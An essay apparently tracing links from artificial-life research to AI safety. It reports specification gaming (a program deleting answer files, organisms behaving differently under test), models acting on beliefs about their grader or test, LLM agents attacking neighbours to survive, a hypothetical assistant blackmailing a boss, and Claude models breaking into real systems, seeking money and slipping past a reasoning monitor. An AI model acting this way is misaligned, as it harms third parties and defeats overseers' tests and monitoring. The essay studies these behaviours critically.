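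For about a year, evolution made the organisms simpler. Blakeslee reported in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* (1997) that the sensory cells had disappeared in every test run. Ray's programmer, Joseph Hart, then found bugs in the sensory system, and the group started a new run on 150 computers on 3 November. This time, the sensory cells survived, and the researchers saw three cases in which a gene had been duplicated and the two copies had begun to diverge. Biologists think this process was important in the evolution of complex animals.

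In *Evolution of Complexity*, Ray later reported that the sensory cells had divided their work between two groups, which made a third cell type. This was a real gain but far short of a Cambrian explosion. Ray released the source code but never organised a mass public network. In *Interview with Tom Ray* in 2006, a virus writer calling himself Second Part To Hell asked him about such a project. Ray, who had by then moved to psychopharmacology, replied that he was not convinced a really large network would produce the result he wanted.

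### Ray against Kurzweil

Ray's hopes for the reserve also shaped his view of artificial intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that computers would match the brain's processing power by about 2020, and that people could create intelligent machines by scanning a brain and copying it connection by connection. In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, his chapter in the 2002 book *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, Ray says that copying the brain repeats the mistake of early film-makers who used a new medium to reproduce an old one by pointing a camera at a stage play.

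He argues that nobody could copy a brain's function exactly in silicon, because the brain works through chemistry, including hormones in the blood and gases that spread through its tissue, and silicon has very different properties. This is a convincing argument that copying a brain would be difficult, but not that it would be impossible. Tierra itself imitates one machine on another with quite a different design, although a brain would be vastly harder to imitate.

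Ray's positive case is better. He asks us to imagine that we are robots who have never encountered carbon-based life, and that someone shows us a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water and asks whether it could be made into a computer. We would never think of neurons. Evolution produced them because it isn't guided by preconceptions, and Ray expected digital evolution to produce forms of intelligence that suit computers and that people could not have imagined. He expected this intelligence to be "fundamentally alien" but to "complement rather than duplicate our talents and abilities".

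If Ray was right that an evolved machine mind would be alien, people could not count on it to share human feelings, as they might with a copied human mind. Bostrom later made a similar point with his orthogonality thesis. But Ray gives no reason to expect human and machine minds to complement each other. Beings with different abilities may still need the same resources, and in Tierra the difference between hosts and parasites let the parasites exploit the hosts.

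Ray also doubted that artificial intelligence would emerge at all, and saw no evidence that people could ever design intelligent software. That doubt is now out of date. He was right that computing power alone would not be enough, but engineers supplied the missing organisation by training neural networks, largely on human writing, rather than by scanning a brain or waiting for digital organisms to evolve one.

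### A posting to the Extropians

Ray proposed the idea of an alien digital mind years before he criticised Kurzweil, and it reached some of the people who were starting to think about superintelligence. The Extropians were a group who hoped technology would free people from limits such as ageing and death. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute, wrote to the group's mailing list in the 1990s.

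On 4 September 1996 Eugene Leitl, a member of the list, posted a long extract from an essay by Ray (1995), *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*. Leitl called it extremely readable but found some of the thinking muddled, and said one could draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. In the extract, Ray suggests that evolution in computers might produce intelligent beings so alien that people would struggle to recognise them. "Forget the Turing test", he adds, referring to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for human in conversation.

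The posting is evidence that the two groups were in contact, but not that one influenced the other. The agent-centred account that Bostrom and others later developed includes a mind very unlike ours, but it mostly leaves out what Ray considered essential, a population of programs that reproduce and adapt to one another.

### Why digital evolution stalled

Ray admitted that, after a long and productive period, the original Tierra "inevitably enters a period of permanent evolutionary stasis". The community of programs had become more complex, but the individual programs generally had not, partly because the environment rewarded little besides fast copying. Parasites and resistant hosts created new problems for one another, but only for a time. The network added further problems, and the programs evolved one extra cell type in response.

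Ray did not know whether the obstacle was temporary. In *Selecting Naturally for Differentiation*, he suggests that digital evolution had not had enough time and space, but also that computers might be a poorer medium for evolution than chemistry. His evolving programs never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information. In *The Code is Alive*, the historian Moynihan asks what today's researchers are waiting for, now that they have serious computing power. Ray had already said in 2006 that even the network experiment "was not about scale". He had tried to build organisms that were ready to diversify, and nobody knew how to do that.

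The stall weakened Farmer and Belin's forecast that human-level intelligence would evolve from simple self-reproducing tools. Ray largely overcame the brittleness that Drexler thought would keep designed machines from evolving, but his programs stopped far short of intelligence, so brittleness was not the only obstacle. People who feared that a small digital organism would evolve into a rival to humanity had less reason to worry in 2000 than in 1990.

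The result is much less reassuring about systems that are already capable when they start to copy themselves, a possibility researchers have since explored with language models. Selection would only have to favour some variants of these systems over others, not create intelligence, and in Tierra it favoured new variants very quickly. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions, long before evolution stalled. Programs could also behave unpredictably even when their evolution was limited. In Avida, a successor to Tierra, some organisms evolved to behave differently when they were being tested.

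## What evolving programs did that their makers did not intend

The story of the Avida organisms that behaved differently under test comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of similar surprises. Lehman and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts by writing to the mailing lists of researchers who work with evolving programs, and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They made the contributors co-authors, including Thomas Ray, whose parasites in Tierra appear among the stories. The final version appeared in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, so the collection is largely the ALife community's own record, though many contributors also work in evolutionary computation, a neighbouring field that uses evolution to solve engineering problems.

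In many of the anecdotes, candidates failed to do what the researcher wanted but still scored well on the fitness function, the researcher's criterion for which candidates breed.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a simulated world with gravity and friction. Each creature had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that drove its joints, and both could evolve. Sims hoped for creatures that walked or crawled, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and scored well by falling over. Some turned somersaults, which carried them further.

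A rough calculation shows why this paid. When a uniform pole of height $h$ topples about its foot, its centre of gravity moves sideways by $h/2$. Over ten seconds, its average speed is

$$\frac{h/2}{10}=\frac{h}{20}.$$

A four-metre pole that falls over during a ten-second test moves its centre two metres, an average of 0.2 metres a second. That is twice the speed of a clumsy crawler that covers one metre. A taller pole scores higher still, and growing taller is a much simpler change than coordinating several limbs. Sims removed the advantage of falling by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

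Peter Krcah met the same problem when he evolved virtual creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some very tall creatures now improved their scores almost tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each had large blocks balanced on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

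### Repairs that deleted the answers

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it. A user writes tests, and versions of the program that pass more of them leave more offspring. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a version's output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared.

The researchers read the high-scoring programs and found they were still broken. One version had deleted the files containing the correct answers. With nothing left to compare, the test code gave full marks to that version and every other one. Unlike Sims's towers, which had scored well without altering the measure, this program damaged it, much as a self-modifying coding agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, later did.

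GenProg also exploited loopholes without altering the tests. When researchers used it to repair a sorting program and checked only that the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list. When they limited processor use, it produced programs that slept forever.

### A force too large to store

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the equipment that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the braking pressure on the drums. Programs scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

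Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the physics simulator. Some solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. Feldt had set the right goal, but the simulator wrongly recorded these landings as causing no stress at all.

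### Organisms that stopped when tested

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. His organisms could also evolve to perform tasks that made their code run faster, and therefore to replicate faster. To keep this second effect out of his results, he tried to block every mutation that raised the replication rate:

1. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment.
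2. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.
3. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

In Ofria's experiment, the digital organisms' replication rates were not supposed to improve, but after holding steady for a while they began to rise. Ofria eventually discovered that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Lehman and colleagues compare this to "playing dead" in front of a predator.

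Among mutants that replicated faster in the main population, the test deleted those that also replicated faster on its fixed inputs and spared any that, by an accident of their code, stopped replicating on them. By repeating the test, Ofria unintentionally selected for organisms that behaved differently inside it than outside. The organisms did not need to understand that they were being tested for this to happen.

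He then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising, because some organisms performed the tasks that earned extra speed only some of the time. A mutant that performs such a task with probability $p$ passes the test with probability $1-p$. Mutants that pass face no further test until they mutate again, so their lineage can benefit from the extra speed many times.

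Ofria finally tracked replication rates along each lineage and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because he no longer had to infer how an organism behaved in the population from how it behaved elsewhere.

In all these cases, selection copied whatever scored well. The researcher's intentions could affect the result only through the score, the simulator and the test. Where these failed to match the intentions, programs evolved that scored well without doing what the researcher wanted. Omohundro's chess robot causes trouble because it plans ahead to protect a goal. The programs here had no plans, so arguing that machines are safe because they lack motives does not rule out this kind of failure. But every exploit stayed inside its experiment, and none of the programs sought resources or power beyond it. These cases support the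 worry that people will specify the wrong thing, but they hardly support the claim that machines will try to take over.

### What a collection of surprises can prove

Well-documented anecdotes prove that evolving programs can surprise their designers, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many evolutionary runs went exactly as expected. Researchers had no reason to submit stories about those runs, and the organisers then chose what they called a "greatest hits" collection from the stories they received. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between what researchers select for and what they intend is "likely the most common way" digital evolution surprises people. This is an informed judgement by experienced practitioners, but they did not measure it, and they suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised.

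The published literature is also biased in the other direction, because papers normally report the final successful experiment and leave out the runs that went wrong. It therefore understates how often evolving programs do things their makers did not intend. Feldt became suspicious because his results were too good, and Ofria because a quantity he had tried to hold constant rose. A loophole that improved a score by a plausible amount would have been harder to notice and might never have reached the collection.

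Some of the surprises were successes. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) had already reported one. The organisms followed a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. One population evolved a way to count steps and stopped exactly at the end. Selection on a score produced this elegant solution the same way it produced the falling towers.

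### From anecdotes to specification gaming

AI safety researchers were worrying about such failures before the collection appeared. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a set of small test worlds built at the AI company DeepMind for learning agents. The problems included "reward gaming" and the "absent supervisor", which tests whether an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. Each agent received a visible reward, but the researchers judged it by a separate performance measure that it could not see. Comparing the two shows where the reward differs from what the researchers intended, provided that they get the hidden measure right.

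The collection added examples of this concern from outside machine learning. Lehman and colleagues drew the connection themselves, and advised anyone writing a fitness function to look for ways to exploit it, as an adversary would. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind merged several lists, including theirs, into *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which covers both agents that exploit a reward and evolutionary algorithms that exploit a fitness function.

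Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated measure in a way its designers did not intend. By 2020, the list of examples had about 60 entries (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*). In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, people judged from video whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera.

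Krakovna and colleagues also argued that better algorithms need better specifications. A weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and produce something close to the intended solution, while a stronger one finds the loophole. They then answered the objection that simulator bugs are irrelevant to the real world. Feldt's simulator failed because its designer had not considered very large forces, and the designer of a traffic system may similarly overlook security flaws in its software. This answer is convincing, although the examples alone do not show how quickly the problem grows with capability.

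### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

Today's leading language models go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can score well by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader rewards. The two approaches often produce the same behaviour during training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In their main honesty test, they worked as follows:

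1. They wrote thousands of false documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They wrote a matching set in which the two preferences are reversed.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

Swapping both preferences at once was necessary. When the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

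The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, late versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

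This is strong evidence that the late version's beliefs about the grader influenced its behaviour. It is less clear how far this generalises, because the o3 results come from a single training run, nearly all the tests are about coding, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

### Models that suspect a test

AI models that detect when they are being tested are a modern counterpart to Ofria's organisms. A model can detect signs of a test without changing its behavior.

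When the AI company Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, it found that the model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) quotes this finding in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and points out that the figure doesn't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

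A small experiment by the LessWrong user peralice comes closest to Ofria's case. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

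Other evidence suggests that models do not always behave better when tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. peralice's added line may have worked partly because it hinted at a purpose as well as announcing a test.

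A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. This can do more harm than the same mistake in Avida, where an organism that stopped on the wrong inputs would only have failed to reproduce. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. In replications of the incident, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation.

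### Where the comparison with evolution breaks down

Evolution and reinforcement learning both strengthen whatever scores well, but neither can strengthen a loophole until some candidate happens to find it. Evolution copies the better of many randomly changed programs, while gradient training usually keeps one network and calculates how to adjust each of its numerical parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The network does not reproduce or compete with other networks, so this kind of training run does not meet the Darwinian conditions.

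More importantly for safety, a language model has learned from human writing what tests and graders are before selection begins, whereas Ofria's organisms began as short programs and selection built their response to one particular set of inputs. Because the model had this knowledge, Højmark and colleagues could change its behaviour by changing what it believed about the grader, without rewarding the new behaviour. No document could have changed an Avida organism in this way. A model that reasons about its grader can also apply that reasoning to a new test, while an evolved reflex works only on inputs like those that produced it.

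This also makes the problem harder to fix. Sims and Ofria could see that something was wrong, change the conditions and let selection continue until the exploit disappeared. Højmark and colleagues argue that training on more varied tasks may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims, and so is not penalised.

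Ofria's final remedy was to stop relying on a separate test and watch the organisms in the population where they lived. The equivalent for AI models is to monitor them in real use, often by having another model read their actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that make such monitoring possible. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

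## The objection that machines have no motives of their own

Inman Harvey, who helped develop evolutionary robotics at the University of Sussex, argues that AI systems have no aims of their own. A model can appear to have them when it works out what its grader rewards. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) concludes that the blame for any robot takeover would belong entirely to human users, because "the robots could not care less". Harvey is an established artificial life researcher. The paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Life*, and *Publications by Inman Harvey* (2024) lists papers at the field's conferences since the 1990s and a keynote talk in 2018.

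Harvey divides AI researchers into two camps. One, which he calls "GOFAIstic" after "good old-fashioned AI", builds programs that compute with symbols. The other, the cybernetic camp, takes its ideas from feedback and living things, and in his account it made deep learning possible. He thinks researchers have overlooked a similar division over what AI is for. Whichever techniques they used, nearly all of them set out to make tools for people, and tools have no motives.

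### Why living things care

Harvey ties motives to mortality. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, defends much the same view and gives more of the biology. With that biology filled in, the argument runs:

1. A living thing has to keep rebuilding and refuelling itself, and it dies if it stops.
2. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for it, and natural selection has favoured organisms that act on the difference.
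3. An AI system does not maintain itself. People supply its power and repair its hardware.
4. It therefore has no goals except those that people give it.
5. A system with no goals of its own has no reason to dominate or exterminate anyone.
6. If an AI system does harm, the blame lies with the people who use it.

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, contrasts a language model with a bacterium, which changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer. If the electricity failed, the model would stop and take no steps to restore the supply. Heylighen adds that people keep AI systems that are useful to them, whereas natural selection kept animals that outcompeted their rivals. He therefore expects AI to be submissive, and worries more about chatbots that flatter users and confirm their delusions.

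The biology is sound and describes today's systems fairly, but engineers could change the facts it relies on. Matthew Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, treats AI's lack of any stake in the outcome as a shortcoming and proposes "self-concern" as a step towards fixing it. It is also unclear what having a stake would mean for software. *Mortal Machines* (2025), a workshop paper from the ALIFE 2025 conference, raises the question of what mortality could mean for a process that people can copy, pause or reset.

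The argument is weaker where it moves from the goals people give a system to the goals they intend it to have. Training can produce tendencies that nobody asked for, as it did when later versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with their grader. Indifference is not clearly reassuring either. *Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?* (2021) reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that an artificial mind without human vulnerability and mortality would be indifferent to human values. Dennett and Harvey both start from machines that cannot die, but Harvey infers that they would not bother to take over, while Dennett worries that they would have no reason to care about us.

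### Brooks on tools and understanding

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had called AI a tool ten years earlier, basing his argument more on what robots of the time could do. Brooks co-edited the proceedings of the fourth artificial life conference and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he suggested that the Roomba might have more intention than any other robot. It circled over a dirty patch because its sensors detected grit in the airflow, but it did not know that people or houses existed. Brooks argued that deep learning could teach a machine to recognise pictures of cats but would not give it "intent" or "wants". He thought an AI with a will of its own was most likely centuries away, though with spectacular luck people might build one with "the intentionality of a lizard" in thirty years.

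Brooks also tried to explain why other people expected so much more. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he warns that words such as "think" and "intelligence" each cover many different abilities. His 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* describes a program that correctly labels a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do this could also say what shape a Frisbee is and roughly how far someone can throw it. The program could not, so observers who credited it with a person's general understanding were mistaken.

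This was a fair warning about the image-labelling programs of 2017, but today's language models answer the Frisbee questions easily. Brooks's point about intent has held up better, but he directed it against malevolent AI, which he said would need an intention to do something and an understanding of human goals. The agent-centred account never relied on malevolence, and the Singularity Institute had specifically warned about indifference.

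The philosopher Margaret Boden, who, like Harvey, worked at Sussex, also argued that robots would not take over because they do not care. Conscious Entities (2018), a philosophy blog, agrees that no current computer has anything like human motivation, but says Boden does not convincingly explain why a computer could never have it.

### A fixed set of possibilities

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that AI built from algorithms cannot, in principle, reach the general intelligence of an organism. Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, had worked with Farmer on chemical networks in the 1980s. The paper's argument starts from affordances, the opportunities for action that a thing offers an organism. A screwdriver can turn screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, because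 new ones appear whenever someone has a new purpose. Organisms discover such uses because they have to survive. An algorithm, according to the paper, can only work within the possibilities that its programmers defined.

The mathematics of 2026 is a hard test of that claim. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions of theoretical computer science in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. One was that the work of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow essentially as the square of the list's length, but the exponent can be 1.9992. An internal model at Anthropic produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. In November, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts counts the conjecture as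 one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

No programmer had anticipated these results. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could still reply that a formal proof is a string of symbols in a language with fixed rules, so the models only found something that was already among the possibilities. This is true, but it makes the limit much less confining than it sounds. Heylighen calculates how many different 500-word answers a language model could write with a vocabulary of 10,000 words:

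$$10{,}000^{500}=10^{2000}.$$

This set includes every plan, harmful or not, that a person could express in 500 of those words. Organisms may still differ from algorithms in the way the three describe, but an algorithm limited to a fixed set of possibilities could still make dangerous discoveries.

### Agency without intelligence

Ali Hossaini of King's College London, who writes from outside the ALife community, agrees with Harvey that current AI systems pursue only the goals that people assign them. But in *Modelling the Threat from AI* (2025), he uses the same biology to argue for a different danger. He says that agency, by which he means the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions, motivates organisms, and that intelligence does not motivate anything. On his account, bacteria had agency long before any organism had a brain. Adapting a definition from Kauffman, he describes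 an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce and capture the energy it needs to sustain itself.

A machine with this kind of agency could do great damage at any level of intelligence. Hossaini writes that a simple robot might spread as zebra mussels do if it could produce its own replacements. *Robot Evolution* (2021) argues similarly that physical robots that evolve might need only animal-level intelligence to do significant harm, and that large numbers of them could cooperate as ants and wasps do. Farmer and Belin's self-reproducing satellites were dangerous for much the same reason.

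Hossaini wants safety rules to be based on measurements of energy rather than guesses about motives. He recommends engineering standards that would stop AI systems from harvesting energy directly from their environment, along with energy audits of digital systems. He also proposes a Search for Emergent Agency on the Internet. Modelled on the search for alien radio signals, it would look for unusual flows of energy and information.

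Inspectors could check compliance with these proposals, but Hossaini's own examples suggest that energy is the wrong test. He names smallpox, a virus, among the invaders that do widespread harm without intelligence, yet he opens his argument by explaining that viruses are not alive because they cannot process energy for themselves. A program could likewise be dangerous while using hardware and electricity that other people pay for. In Tierra, parasites reproduced by running the copying code in their hosts' memory. An energy audit would have missed them because the computer did the same amount of work whichever programs filled its memory.

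### Self-protection without an instinct

Instrumental convergence does not require an instinct for survival, because an agent may protect itself for the sake of some other goal. Suppose an agent scores 100 points for finishing a task, and there is a 30% chance that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch would cut that chance to 5%, but would cost the agent $c$ points. Its expected scores are

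$$\text{leave the switch: } 0.70\times100=70,\qquad \text{disable it: } 0.95\times100-c=95-c.$$

The agent does better by disabling the switch whenever $c$ is less than 25. The calculation gives no value to staying alive, so an agent indifferent to its own survival would reach the same answer. But if disabling the switch lost the agent 40 points, it would do better to leave the switch alone.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the claim in this conditional form. Continued operation and extra resources are useful to a system only when the expected benefits exceed the costs, and even a clear incentive does not show that a trained system will act on it, let alone succeed. The philosopher David Thorstad, who is more sceptical, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough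 to show that AI would seek power and disempower humanity. These are serious criticisms of the agent-centred account, but neither is enough to support Harvey's argument, which requires that a system without stakes have no reason at all to protect itself.

*Moral zombies* (2021) argues that Omohundro's word "drive" is misleading because it suggests that algorithms feel a pull towards their goals as people do. Algorithms probably feel no such pull, but Omohundro did not use the word in that sense, and his chess robot would not need feelings to resist being switched off.

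Heylighen objects on computational grounds. A chess game of 60 turns with about 30 possible moves at each has $30^{60}$, or about $4\times10^{88}$, possible sequences of moves, and real life has far more possibilities than chess. No machine could work out which of them best serves its goal, so he concludes that a goal-maximising superintelligence cannot exist. This rules out a perfect maximiser, but a plan can be useful without being perfect. In 1997 a chess program beat the world champion while examining only a tiny fraction of those sequences.

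Heylighen also gives an example that weakens his own case. In it, an AI assistant learns that its user is about to lose a job, and looks for incriminating information with which to blackmail the user's boss. Heylighen expects developers to prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails. But the assistant has no selfish aim, and it still does something seriously wrong that its user never requested. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who doubts that AI will become selfish, accepts that deception does not need a selfish aim either.

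Heylighen also argues that language models absorb human values from human writing, which is why a model is very unlikely to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with approval. But human writing is also full of people trying to stay alive. If a model can pick up ethics from text without having a body, it might pick up self-preservation in the same way.

### Language models in a world of scarce energy

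Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami of the University of Tokyo tested this possibility in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). Ikegami is a long-standing member of the ALife community. They had language models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used two units of energy to move, one to stay put and 150 to reproduce. It gained 50 units when it reached a food source and died if it ran out of energy. Agents could also share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

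When food was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being asked, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami then ran two harsher tests with eight models. In the first, they placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food, then repeated the test with an added sentence telling each agent it was a player in a simulation game. In the second, they ordered a single agent to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of lethal poison.

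| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed the order despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

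When the route to the treasure was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives models survival habits that can override their instructions.

There were probably only six trials in each condition, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so GPT-4o's fall from 83% to 17% would be a fall from five attacks to one. If the sentence about a game had made no difference, chance would still have split those six attacks at least this unevenly about 8% of the time. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami also write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both larger models, never attacked and always obeyed the order to cross the poison.

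The instructions may have suggested some of the behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami told the agents that they could "die" and could "attack and kill" others, and asked them to describe their "thoughts and feelings". They saw similar results with milder words for the attack, which partly answers this concern. They take GPT-4o's drop in aggression as a sign that its earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop could equally mean that the model was playing the role the text seemed to suggest, since a survival instinct should persist even when a game is mentioned.

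The poison test is also hard to interpret because the agents may have had either of two motives for caution. The models that always obeyed advanced an average of 6.7 steps, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so the poison probably killed them on the way. An agent that refused to enter may have been protecting itself, or may have recognised that it could not collect the treasure if it died. Omohundro's argument predicts the second motive, but the results don't show which one the agents had.

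*Generative models of living development* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot establish genuine agency in an artificial system. By that standard, the experiment shows that systems with no evolutionary history and nothing to lose can act as though they want to live, but not that any model actually wanted to. Such behaviour would still be a problem for the owner of anything valuable that the system controlled.

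### Harm in the course of an assigned task

The most direct evidence comes from real computer systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic analysed four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. These cases are separate from the one at the UK's AI Security Institute.

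Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they would risk harm to complete the task. One model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to obtain money and accounts that would help it finish. When researchers replayed parts of its run with stronger hints that the targets were real, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

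Anthropic was investigating its own models and had arranged for METR, an outside evaluator, to examine the cases independently. Anthropic's findings support an important part of Harvey's argument. It found no sign that any model had goals beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to escape oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, which a system with a drive to keep going would be unlikely to do. Neither these incidents nor the Tokyo simulation gives evidence of drives that evolved through competition between AI systems.

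But Harvey's conclusion about human users does not follow. The people running the exercises asked for attacks on a simulated target, and someone set up the network incorrectly, but none of them asked for an attack on an outside organisation. We can hold them and the developer responsible without assuming that the danger came from deliberate misuse, just as we can hold a company responsible for a faulty boiler that nobody misused. The models chose many of the harmful steps themselves during runs of 10 to 34 hours. Mythos 5's search for money was also a small case of the resource gathering that Omohundro predicted.

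This matters for monitoring because a system can do harm without showing hostility or self-interest. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have caught the other incidents Anthropic tested but missed the one involving Mythos 5, whose reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as only a simulation. Monitors that can block a model's actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

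## The debate over whether open-ended AI can be made safe

The Claude models that broke into outside systems were working on tasks people had given them, but an open-ended search has no final task. It is an algorithm that looks for novelty or diversity, by evolution or other means, and the people who run it do not know what it will find. In *Open-endedness* (2017), Stanley, Lehman and Soros, who all belong to the artificial life community, called building a truly inexhaustible search of this kind a grand challenge for computer science. They described evolution on Earth as a single run of an algorithm that invented all of nature and is still going, whereas an ordinary machine learning program stops once it has an answer. Since evolution produced human intelligence, they thought open-endedness might be a path to general AI.

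### The case against objectives

In 2007 Kenneth Stanley was using Picbreeder, a website that he and his students had created for breeding pictures. The site showed 15 variations on an image, the user picked the most interesting, and the site generated new variations on that one (Quanta Magazine, 2019). Stanley started from an alien face and wanted more alien faces, but he ended up with a car. "None of this theory would exist if I hadn't bred that car," he recalls in an article by his university, UCF (2015). When researchers later had the same kind of algorithm aim for images that users had already bred, it failed to reach the more complex ones.

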